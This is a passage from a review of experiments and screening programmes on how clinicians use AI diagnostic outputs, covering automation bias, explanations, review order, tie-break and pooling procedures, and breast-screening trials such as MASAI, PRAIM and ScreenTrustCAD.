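A clinician can reach the same wrong diagnosis as a system without following its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients who were chosen to be difficult to diagnose. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to all 260 consultations and generated suggestions, but the physicians saw them in only 140.

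Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations where they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% where they could not. The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because physicians without it could not use any other reference either. The accuracy of the first-listed diagnosis improved less, and that improvement may have been due to chance.

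Physicians' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong leading suggestion in 55.8% of consultations when the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% when it was hidden. Physicians would therefore have made many of these errors without the assistant, so not every match is evidence of automation bias. The difference is 17 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 37, so the experiment does not establish that seeing wrong suggestions did harm.

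The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest cases and among the physicians who did worst without it. This finding could be the statistical illusion that Yu and colleagues describe, because Cusacovich and colleagues used the same unaided diagnoses to measure both ability and benefit. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the finding only as a hypothesis.

Pathologists who interpreted lung tissue also made many errors that the system did not cause. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these. The same pathologist had been right without assistance in only 12 of the 93 and already wrong in the other 81, so counting every match as a lost right diagnosis would greatly overstate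 the loss. Many of the 81 may be false confirmations, in which the model's wrong prediction agreed with the pathologist's own wrong diagnosis.

### Well-placed trust in 736 decisions

Well-placed trust requires a clinician to follow right outputs and reject wrong ones, if both kinds of mistake matter. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both abilities in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with passages from its sources, and could change their own answer. CORA searches guidelines and textbooks before a language model writes its answer.

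The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues report enough counts to work out what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64%) in which only CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (65%) in which only their own first answer was right. In the other 17, they gave up their right answer after seeing CORA's wrong one, the kind of error expected from automation bias. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 decisions in which CORA was right, including 6 in which their own first answer had also been right. Physicians therefore erred almost four times as often by rejecting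 right advice as by following wrong advice.

Chanda and colleagues call this pattern appropriate reliance because physicians followed right advice more often than wrong advice, but they add that this reliance was still poorly calibrated. The counts support this criticism. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who always adopted its answer would have done better than those in the experiment.

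The track-record argument for preemption assumes that clinicians will usually be wrong when they override a better system, and here they were. Excluding decisions in which both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, physicians rejected CORA's answer 98 times and were right 31 times, just under a third. They would have needed to be right more than half the time to improve on CORA.

The experiment gave physicians little chance to do so. CORA received everything in each question, so physicians had no extra information, such as an old scan or a conversation with the patient. The questions were also multiple-choice and came from public collections that may have been in its language model's training data. On open-ended questions from newly published case reports, a version using the same model was right only 62% of the time. The two question formats are not directly comparable, but overriding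 CORA would probably be a better strategy on cases like those than it was in the experiment.

The two percentages also don't measure how much each mistake would harm the patient. As with the follow-up scan, a physician may reasonably act on an output that is probably wrong, or reject one that is probably right, if the opposite mistake would do far more harm. Whether to trust the system therefore depends on how often it is right in disagreements like this one and on how much each error would harm the patient.

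### Explanations and citations

Defenders of transparency hope that explanations can help clinicians decide which outputs to follow. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without a language model. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

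The radiologists who saw the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without a model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw the single diagnosis or the list were not clearly more accurate than those who worked without a model.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis in 30% of assessments with step-by-step reasoning. With the list, they gave the model's first diagnosis in 63% or 80%, depending on whether the explanation was right. With a single diagnosis and little or no explanation, they gave that diagnosis in 25% or 31%, so step-by-step reasoning was no better than a bare answer at protecting them from wrong advice.

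The step-by-step output may have had an advantage over the bare answer partly because the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it did not (75%). Radiologists also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when they came with an argument. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the output was right. It was not significant when they included only cases in which all three forms of output were right or all three were wrong, but this left fewer cases in which the model's help could make a difference.

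The result for lists matters because language models usually give several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

Citations had a stronger and more worrying association with trust in Chanda's experiment. Physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When only CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of decisions if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 92% of decisions if they thought no passage supported CORA's, but in only 35% (8 of 23) if they thought at least one did.

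Apparent support was still useful evidence that CORA was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found support, and 66% of the time when they did not. But a passage about the right disease can look like proof of a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and 23 decisions is a very small sample. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may also have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

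Sarah Jabbour and co-authors tested explanations of deliberately biased models in 2023. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and the biased predictions made their diagnoses less accurate. Heat maps explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The result gives some experimental support to Durán and Jongsma's doubt about explanations as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and co-authors in which explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

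### Confidence scores and training

In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists saw the system's probabilities and still did worse when those probabilities were in the middle of the range. A confidence score is simpler than an explanation, but to interpret a score of 50%, the radiologists would have needed to know how much it added to what they had already seen.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a signal that clinicians can use more easily. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from the average of three other language models.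 This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the group that saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging evidence that a warning about a particular case can help. The overall score does not show whether physicians rejected more errors, accepted more correct suggestions, or both. The researchers also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The warning may work less well in practice. Three other models can probably detect an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to detect one they would have made themselves.

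General training did not prevent either mistake. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, but flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the system's performance record and 50 example cases, and required them to pass a comprehension test, but the radiologists still combined the evidence badly. Neither experiment included an untrained comparison group, so training may still have reduced these errors.

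Physicians may also find it hard to judge how good a model is from its answers. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to score and rank analyses of clinical cases. The physicians saw models with better benchmark results as more capable, but saw less difference among the best models. A physician might therefore rate a very good model only slightly above a good one. The benchmark figure in the traffic-light trial was meant to correct such expectations about a model's ability.

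### Error rates and written cases

Researchers need many wrong outputs to measure how clinicians respond to them, so error rates in experiments are often far higher than those of the systems hospitals would use. In the Pakistani trial, half of the suggestions to the group given flawed advice were wrong, compared with 2.3% of the predictions in the lung pathology trial. If each wrong suggestion lowers the score on its case by 28 points, the average score falls by 14 points at an error rate of 50% and by 1.4 points at an error rate of 5%.

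This calculation assumes that physicians check outputs as carefully when errors are rare as when they are common. After hundreds of right outputs, they may check less, and each remaining error would then do more harm. On the other hand, physicians in an experiment with many obvious errors may become suspicious and reject right advice too. With a better model, physicians also have fewer chances to be misled, but each override is more likely to replace a right answer.

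Written cases are simpler than real care because someone has already selected the relevant facts, and the physician cannot examine the patient or wait to see whether the symptoms change. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real care in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This comparison would probably have revealed wholesale copying, but it might have missed a few wrongly adopted diagnoses.

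The participants in the written-case experiments also knew that their mistakes couldn't harm a patient. They might have checked a doubtful output more carefully if a mistake could have delayed someone's cancer treatment, or followed it more readily if they feared having to justify an override. Most of the experiments required an immediate diagnosis, whereas a physician who is unsure about a box the system has drawn on a chest scan can order another scan before deciding whether the system is right.

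## Experiments on the order and form of review

A hospital that can't make a diagnostic system more accurate can still change how physicians review its output. It could hide the box the system draws on a chest scan until the physician has recorded a diagnosis, or have a colleague read every scan on which the physician and the system differ. Researchers have compared such procedures while keeping the system the same, mostly using images or written cases from past patients.

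### Committing to a diagnosis first

Kempt and Nagel want physicians to make a diagnosis before seeing the system's output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the system's predictions together with each X-ray. The other group had to record provisional answers before seeing the predictions, and could then revise those answers.

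The radiologists who answered before seeing the system's predictions agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised an answer after seeing a different prediction. Answering first therefore helped them avoid some of the system's errors, but it also led them to miss some of its correct predictions. Because the system was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its predictions from the start did slightly better overall. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made little difference. Both groups took about the same time, but those who answered first found the system less useful.

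The order also affected requests for second opinions. Radiologists could mark any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. When they disagreed with the system, those who had answered first were less likely to ask for one, perhaps because recording an answer had made them more confident in it. This is a problem for Kempt and Nagel's rule, which relies on the physicians who disagree with the system to call a colleague. A hospital that adopts the rule should probably have the software send disputed cases to a colleague automatically.

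Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a language model. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Of the 70, 27 could use the model from the start, while the other 43 wrote down their own answers before consulting it. The model, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, could compare its diagnoses with the physician's, criticise each one and answer questions.

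Physicians who used the model first scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who used it second scored 82%. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who used the model first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The group that used the model second had scored 75% before consulting it. Some of their improvement may have come from reconsidering the case, since no group took a second look without the model. After the second look, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

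Physicians who used the model first took about ten and a half minutes per case. Those who used it second took about a minute longer, but the difference could be due to chance. At least 95% of the physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so other physicians may be less enthusiastic.

Neither study shows that physicians diagnose more accurately when they commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's output. The better reasons for committing first are that it keeps physicians practiced in diagnosis and records what they thought without the system.

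### A second opinion that echoes the first

A physician who goes first can also influence the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who had already made a diagnosis pasted it into the conversation along with the case. The researchers had told the model to ignore it and analyse the case independently. In 58 cases examined later, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. The title of another paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), describes the same danger.

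A physician who sees their diagnosis on the model's list may take it as independent support when the model is partly repeating what the physician entered. If the diagnosis is wrong, the procedure has falsely confirmed it. Software could avoid this by storing the physician's diagnosis separately and giving the model only the facts of the case. The CT system does not have this problem because it receives only the scan.

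### Friction and withheld verdicts

Requiring an answer before the output appears is a form of cognitive forcing, a deliberate obstacle meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Other designs show the output only on request or make the user wait for it. Zana Buçinca and co-authors published an influential test of these designs in 2021, with laypeople and outside medicine. According to Fogliato and colleagues, participants in that test relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first. Cognitive forcing has generally improved people's decisions but slowed them, although the veterinary radiologists took no longer.

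Federico Cabitza and co-authors have gone further, with protocols in which the system withholds its verdict or gives reasons for several possible verdicts. If the CT system gave reasons for calling the spot a nodule and reasons for calling it a vessel, the physician would have no single answer to copy and would have to weigh the evidence.

But withholding the verdict of an accurate system can also remove its most useful information. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested this in 2019 by asking people to recognise fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time unaided, and a program was right 87% of the time. Estimates in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) imply that participants who saw only the program's clues, such as highlighted words, were 17 to 20 percentage points less accurate than those who saw its verdict and accuracy rate. Physicians might make better use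 of clues, because they know far more about scans than these participants knew about fake reviews.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, suggests showing an output only to clinicians who are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal in which the system would handle cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to clinicians. Confident radiologists would then not see the uncertain predictions that did harm in the experiment. However, a clinician who was confident and wrong about one of the remaining cases would not see an output that might correct them.

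### A second reader who breaks the tie

Berger and colleagues mainly studied a procedure much like the rule of disagreement. In their procedure, a person and a system judge a case independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, pairing people who had judged the same case without advice. They compared the results with those of people who saw the system's advice and made the final decision alone.

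The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 points. Four of the datasets were medical.

| Task and clinicians | Gain over advice, in percentage points (95% interval) | Cases that needed a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
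| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

The gain came from disagreements in which the system was right. People who saw its advice adopted it in only 34% of these cases, whereas a second person who judged the case afresh reached the right answer in 71%. When the system was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The procedure still improved accuracy overall because the system was right in 77% of all cases. With a much less accurate system, the procedure could reduce a hospital's diagnostic accuracy.

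The comparison also favours the tie-break because it uses an extra person in many cases. A fairer test would use a second clinician in both procedures. The result also depended on who broke the tie. In five datasets, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of participants made the procedure 6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, depending on how good the first person was, while one from the least accurate third made it 1 to 3 points less accurate. Kempt and Nagel's rule requires only another physician, but these results suggest choosing an experienced one.

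In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the same procedure with a majority vote of three people. The procedure was more accurate than the vote in all six datasets, including two on skin cancer, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the system alone in every dataset. The rule of disagreement did better than the system in the earlier calculation with 1,000 patients because every error there was independent, whereas in these datasets people's answers overlapped with one another's and with the system's.

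A hospital that cared only about accuracy on such tasks would therefore let the system decide. Kempt and Nagel could still defend their rule by arguing that someone must be able to answer for the diagnosis. The simulations do not test that part of their argument. In them, the second person did not know about the dispute and never spoke to the first, and no physician in charge made the final decision.

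### Pooling physicians' and models' diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, developed a way to combine lists of possible diseases, which a yes-or-no vote can't do, and tested it on 2,133 written cases. They had 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians and asked each of five language models for the five most likely diagnoses in every case.

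Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second place, a third for third place, and so on. If a physician lists pneumonia and then a clot, a model lists a clot and then cancer, and the two lists have equal weight, the clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and cancer 0.5. The researchers gave more weight to more accurate sources, using some of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them.

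Adding one physician to a model produced better results than either achieved alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. This was because physicians and models made different mistakes. Models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. Two models were also more likely than a physician and a model to give the same wrong answer.

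This is good evidence for combining different kinds of judgement, but the benefit may be smaller in practice. The physicians had diagnosed the cases on an online training platform whose editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gain as an upper limit. The models included GPT-4 and others that are now old, and adding physicians helped the best model least, so a physician's list might add less to current models.

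Pooling did not require the physician or the model to explain or defend a diagnosis. A patient who asked why the clot ranked first could learn how many points it had received, but not which findings the physician's and the model's diagnoses were each based on. A physician would still have to review the pooled list and decide whether it made sense for that patient.

### Soundboards and panels

The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing a sounding board, because physicians could discuss their reasoning and the model's with the model itself. One physician pointed out that the patient's temperature was only 99.6 °F, so there was no fever as the model had said, and the model accepted the correction. A separate colleague might have found the error without prompting, but the model was commenting on its own output. Many physicians did not discuss the case with the model. Of the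 43 who had made a diagnosis first, 14 entered only the required text, although all 14 changed some of their answers.

Evidence on panels of physicians is limited, even without AI. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* noted in 2019 that there was little evidence on how much team diagnosis improved accuracy, although many people considered it superior.

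*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (2026), a study from South Africa by Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, gives some idea of how a panel might work with diagnostic systems. Each panel had two internists or two paediatricians, who studied a hospital case separately and then met to agree on a diagnosis. They scored a language model's diagnosis only after that, so they did not use the model's output to reach their own.

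The panels' scores were not very consistent. When a second set of panels re-scored 30 of the models' diagnoses with less information about the patients, they gave exactly the same score on a five-point scale only 30% to 37% of the time. A hospital that sends disputed cases to a panel should expect some decisions to depend on who is on the panel.

### A jury of language models

The panels reviewed 300 cases, but scoring every model's diagnosis would have taken far too long. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the project needed more than 10,000 separate scores. Rouillard and colleagues therefore used three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as a jury to score 3,334 diagnoses. The jury compared each diagnosis with the expert panel's and rated its accuracy, safety and other qualities. The final score was the average of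 the three models' scores.

The jury was stricter than the panels but ranked diagnoses in a similar order. It seldom missed risks that the original panels had identified. Of the diagnoses those panels considered risky for the patient, the jury rated about 4% much safer than they had, compared with about 17% for the second panels. The 17% figure is very uncertain because the second panels re-scored so few diagnoses.

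The researchers also used the jury to choose cases for expert review. For this purpose, the jury treated the diagnosis made on the hospital ward as correct and scored the models' diagnoses against it. If every model scored badly on safety, either the models' diagnoses or the ward's diagnosis was wrong. The researchers chose 54% of the 300 cases this way. The panels disagreed with the ward's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, and were more likely to disagree when the models' safety scores were low.

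This procedure is similar to the rule of disagreement, but it compares the ward's diagnosis with those of many models and sends the case to two specialists. It could help a hospital use scarce specialists well. But the 137 disagreements can't be used to estimate how often ward diagnoses are wrong, because the researchers deliberately selected many suspicious cases.

Three models are also not equivalent to three independent colleagues. For eight diagnoses, at least one juror seriously underestimated the risk, and for five of these, most of the jury did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language models that judged medical answers were all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same answers. A hospital would have to check a jury against its own specialists, because the models can agree or have a reputation for strictness and still be wrong.

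Language models can also write opinions like those a panel of specialists might give. *AI Consilium* has physicians rate the quality of these opinions but does not test whether reading them improves a physician's decisions.

### How the tests compare with the proposals

Each experiment covers only part of what the philosophers propose.

| Proposed step | Closest test | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
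| Make a diagnosis before seeing the output | Fogliato and colleagues; Everett and colleagues | Effects on patients |
| Consult another physician after a disagreement | Berger and colleagues | Discussion, and a physician in charge who makes the final decision |
| Get another opinion even after agreement | Zöller and colleagues | An exchange of reasons, and a person who decides |
| Explain the output and one's own reasoning to a soundboard | Everett and colleagues | A human colleague |
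| Discuss the output as a panel | Rouillard and colleagues | Use of the output in reaching a diagnosis |

The largest gap in this research is the exchange of reasons between colleagues, which is central to Kempt and Nagel's argument. The tie-break and pooling studies combined people's answers without letting them talk. To find out whether talking helps, researchers could give disputed cases to pairs of physicians, let half the pairs discuss them, and have the physicians in the other pairs submit diagnoses separately.

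### Looking for false confirmations

The tie-break procedure accepts every agreement, including false confirmations. Averages from Berger and colleagues suggest roughly how common these were. The system was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in 13%. Each question had only two possible answers, so in the other 10% both gave the same wrong answer.

The person and the system agreed in about 66% of cases, so roughly one agreement in seven was a false confirmation. False confirmations account for about four in ten of the errors left after the tie-break. The rate of false confirmation may be lower for trained clinicians, because six of the ten datasets were not medical and some of the tasks were very hard for people.

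When a physician and a system are both wrong, the error is easier to detect if the system gives a specific disease rather than only "normal" or "abnormal", because two wrong answers to a two-way question always match. In the cases that Zöller and colleagues studied, an individual physician and a given model both failed to list the right diagnosis 24% to 34% of the time. But they often ranked different wrong diseases first, and a rule that compared their leading diagnoses would have sent those cases for review.

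Pooling several physicians' diagnoses can catch some errors that a physician and a model share, because the other physicians judge the case whether or not those two agree. Groups of five physicians listed the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed, compared with 30% to 38% for one physician. A hospital could use such a group to audit a sample of the cases in which the physician and the model agree.

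These studies do not measure how a clinician's behaviour changes when a model's output matches their diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of physicians in each group said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their lists of possible diagnoses, but the survey did not separate correct lists from incorrect ones. To measure the effect directly, researchers could start with physicians who had made a wrong diagnosis, show half of them an output that matched it and the others no output, and count how many in each group ordered another test.

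## Results from screening programmes and routine care

In European breast screening, a group similar to a peer panel already decides which women with doubtful mammograms to recall. Several programmes have added a machine-learning system to this procedure, so researchers can count how often panels accept the system's outputs and how many of the women they recall have cancer.

### Double reading and arbitration

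Suppose a 58-year-old woman without symptoms has a mammogram that shows a faint spot 8 millimetres across. In Germany, two radiologists read it independently. If both call it normal, she has her next routine mammogram in two years. If either finds the spot suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. They can dismiss the finding or recall the woman for ultrasound, more detailed images or other tests.

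Double-reading procedures vary between programmes. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment. British centres call the final step arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* that some centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also do so when both want to recall the woman. Even without AI, this step mainly protects healthy women from unnecessary recall. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports research by Nuala Healy and co-authors in which consensus review lowered recall rates without affecting cancer detection.

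A system can join the screening procedure at different points. In Sweden's MASAI trial, it scores the mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read it. In Germany's PRAIM study, a radiologist reads the mammogram first and gets an alert only after calling it normal when the system rates it highly suspicious. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, the system is a third reader, and its flag alone is enough to send the mammogram to the panel. If the system flags a spot and the radiologists see nothing wrong, they can dismiss the output themselves in MASAI and PRAIM, but in ScreenTrustCAD only the panel can.

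### MASAI, a randomised trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start, but looked at the images once before turning on the marks that showed suspicious areas.

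The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
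| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, as in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, and found more cancers without recalling noticeably more healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the researchers' aim.

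The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because a cancer counted as missed only if a doctor diagnosed it before the next screening or within two years. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group, based on the rates in the table). Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have harmed the woman. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, although none of the increase was in the low-grade ones that are least likely to become dangerous.

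Because MASAI was randomised, it gives strong evidence that the whole procedure worked at least as well as double reading. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the radiologists' freedom to reject both. The mammograms in the top 1% of risk give some indication. The researchers told radiologists to recall women with these mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported 490 such mammograms. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer.

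In the full trial, radiologists dismissed about 400 of 655 mammograms in this category. Only about 82 cancers appeared between screenings in the entire AI group, so at least 318 of the 400 dismissals, or about four in five, were not followed by such a cancer. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 82 women would have had lower scores. Radiologists who always followed the system would have recalled all 400.

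The increase in cancers found at screening was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the system more as they learned which of the recalled women had cancer. The difference could also be due to chance, but most of the experiments with written cases lacked this kind of regular feedback. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit with one system and one make of mammography machine, so other programmes may get different results.

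### PRAIM's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use software with AI. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. As a safety net, if a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

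| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 2,233 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and about half of those they accepted led to a recall. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 18% of all recalled women in the AI group after statistical adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. This claim may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist reading the same mammogram could have noticed some of them without an alert.

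The opposite kind of disagreement was much less productive. Radiologists sent 8,032 mammograms to the conference although the software had tagged them as normal. This led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers, so about 1% of the recalled women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the AI group would have had 15% fewer recalls and 17% more detected cancers than the control group. But those 20 women would have received a false normal result.

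Overall, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. These estimates depend heavily on adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Adjustment was needed because some radiologists used the AI software to read mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the suspicious ones, which put more women with cancer into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues checked their adjustment in several ways and got similar results each time, but the MASAI comparison did not need this adjustment.

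It is also unknown how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer. Until follow-up shows this, it is unclear whether the radiologists were right to reject the alerts or missed cancers.

### Mammograms that only the system flagged

ScreenTrustCAD was a prospective, non-randomised study in which two radiologists and a machine-learning system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. A panel discussed every mammogram that any of the three had flagged. Because every woman had all three readings, differences between groups of women could not distort the comparison. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the system alone found about as many as two radiologists. The panel still decided whom to recall in both cases, so the second result does not show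 how the system would perform without human review.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined what the panel did with each combination of flags.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
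| System and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the system | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panel recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram as when only the system had, but the women recalled after a radiologist's flag alone were much less likely to have cancer. The panel also gave more weight to a second radiologist's flag than to the system's. When both radiologists had flagged a mammogram and the system had not, the panel recalled more than half of the women and found cancer in one in 40 of those it recalled. When the system and only one radiologist had flagged it, the panel recalled a smaller share of the women and found cancer in one in four of those it recalled. This difference would make sense if two radiologists tend to be misled by the same harmless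 features, as the calculations with correlated errors assumed.

Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists rely more on one another than on the system. Their figures do not prove that the panel was wrong to dismiss 1,800 of the system's flags, because the 22% covers only the women the panel recalled. The panel may have picked out the few mammograms with visible signs of cancer and dismissed many with almost none. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledge the signs in these images may have been less obvious to a radiologist. They plan to check which of the dismissed women later developed cancer.

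Three studies from elsewhere report similar decisions, though none was randomised. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026) had further readers in Aberdeen review mammograms that the system flagged after routine double reading had ended without a recall. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arrangement in Hungary, where one experienced radiologist reviewed each flag. Several of the researchers on the Hungarian study worked for the company that made the system. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026) sent the system's flags to a consensus conference in Germany.

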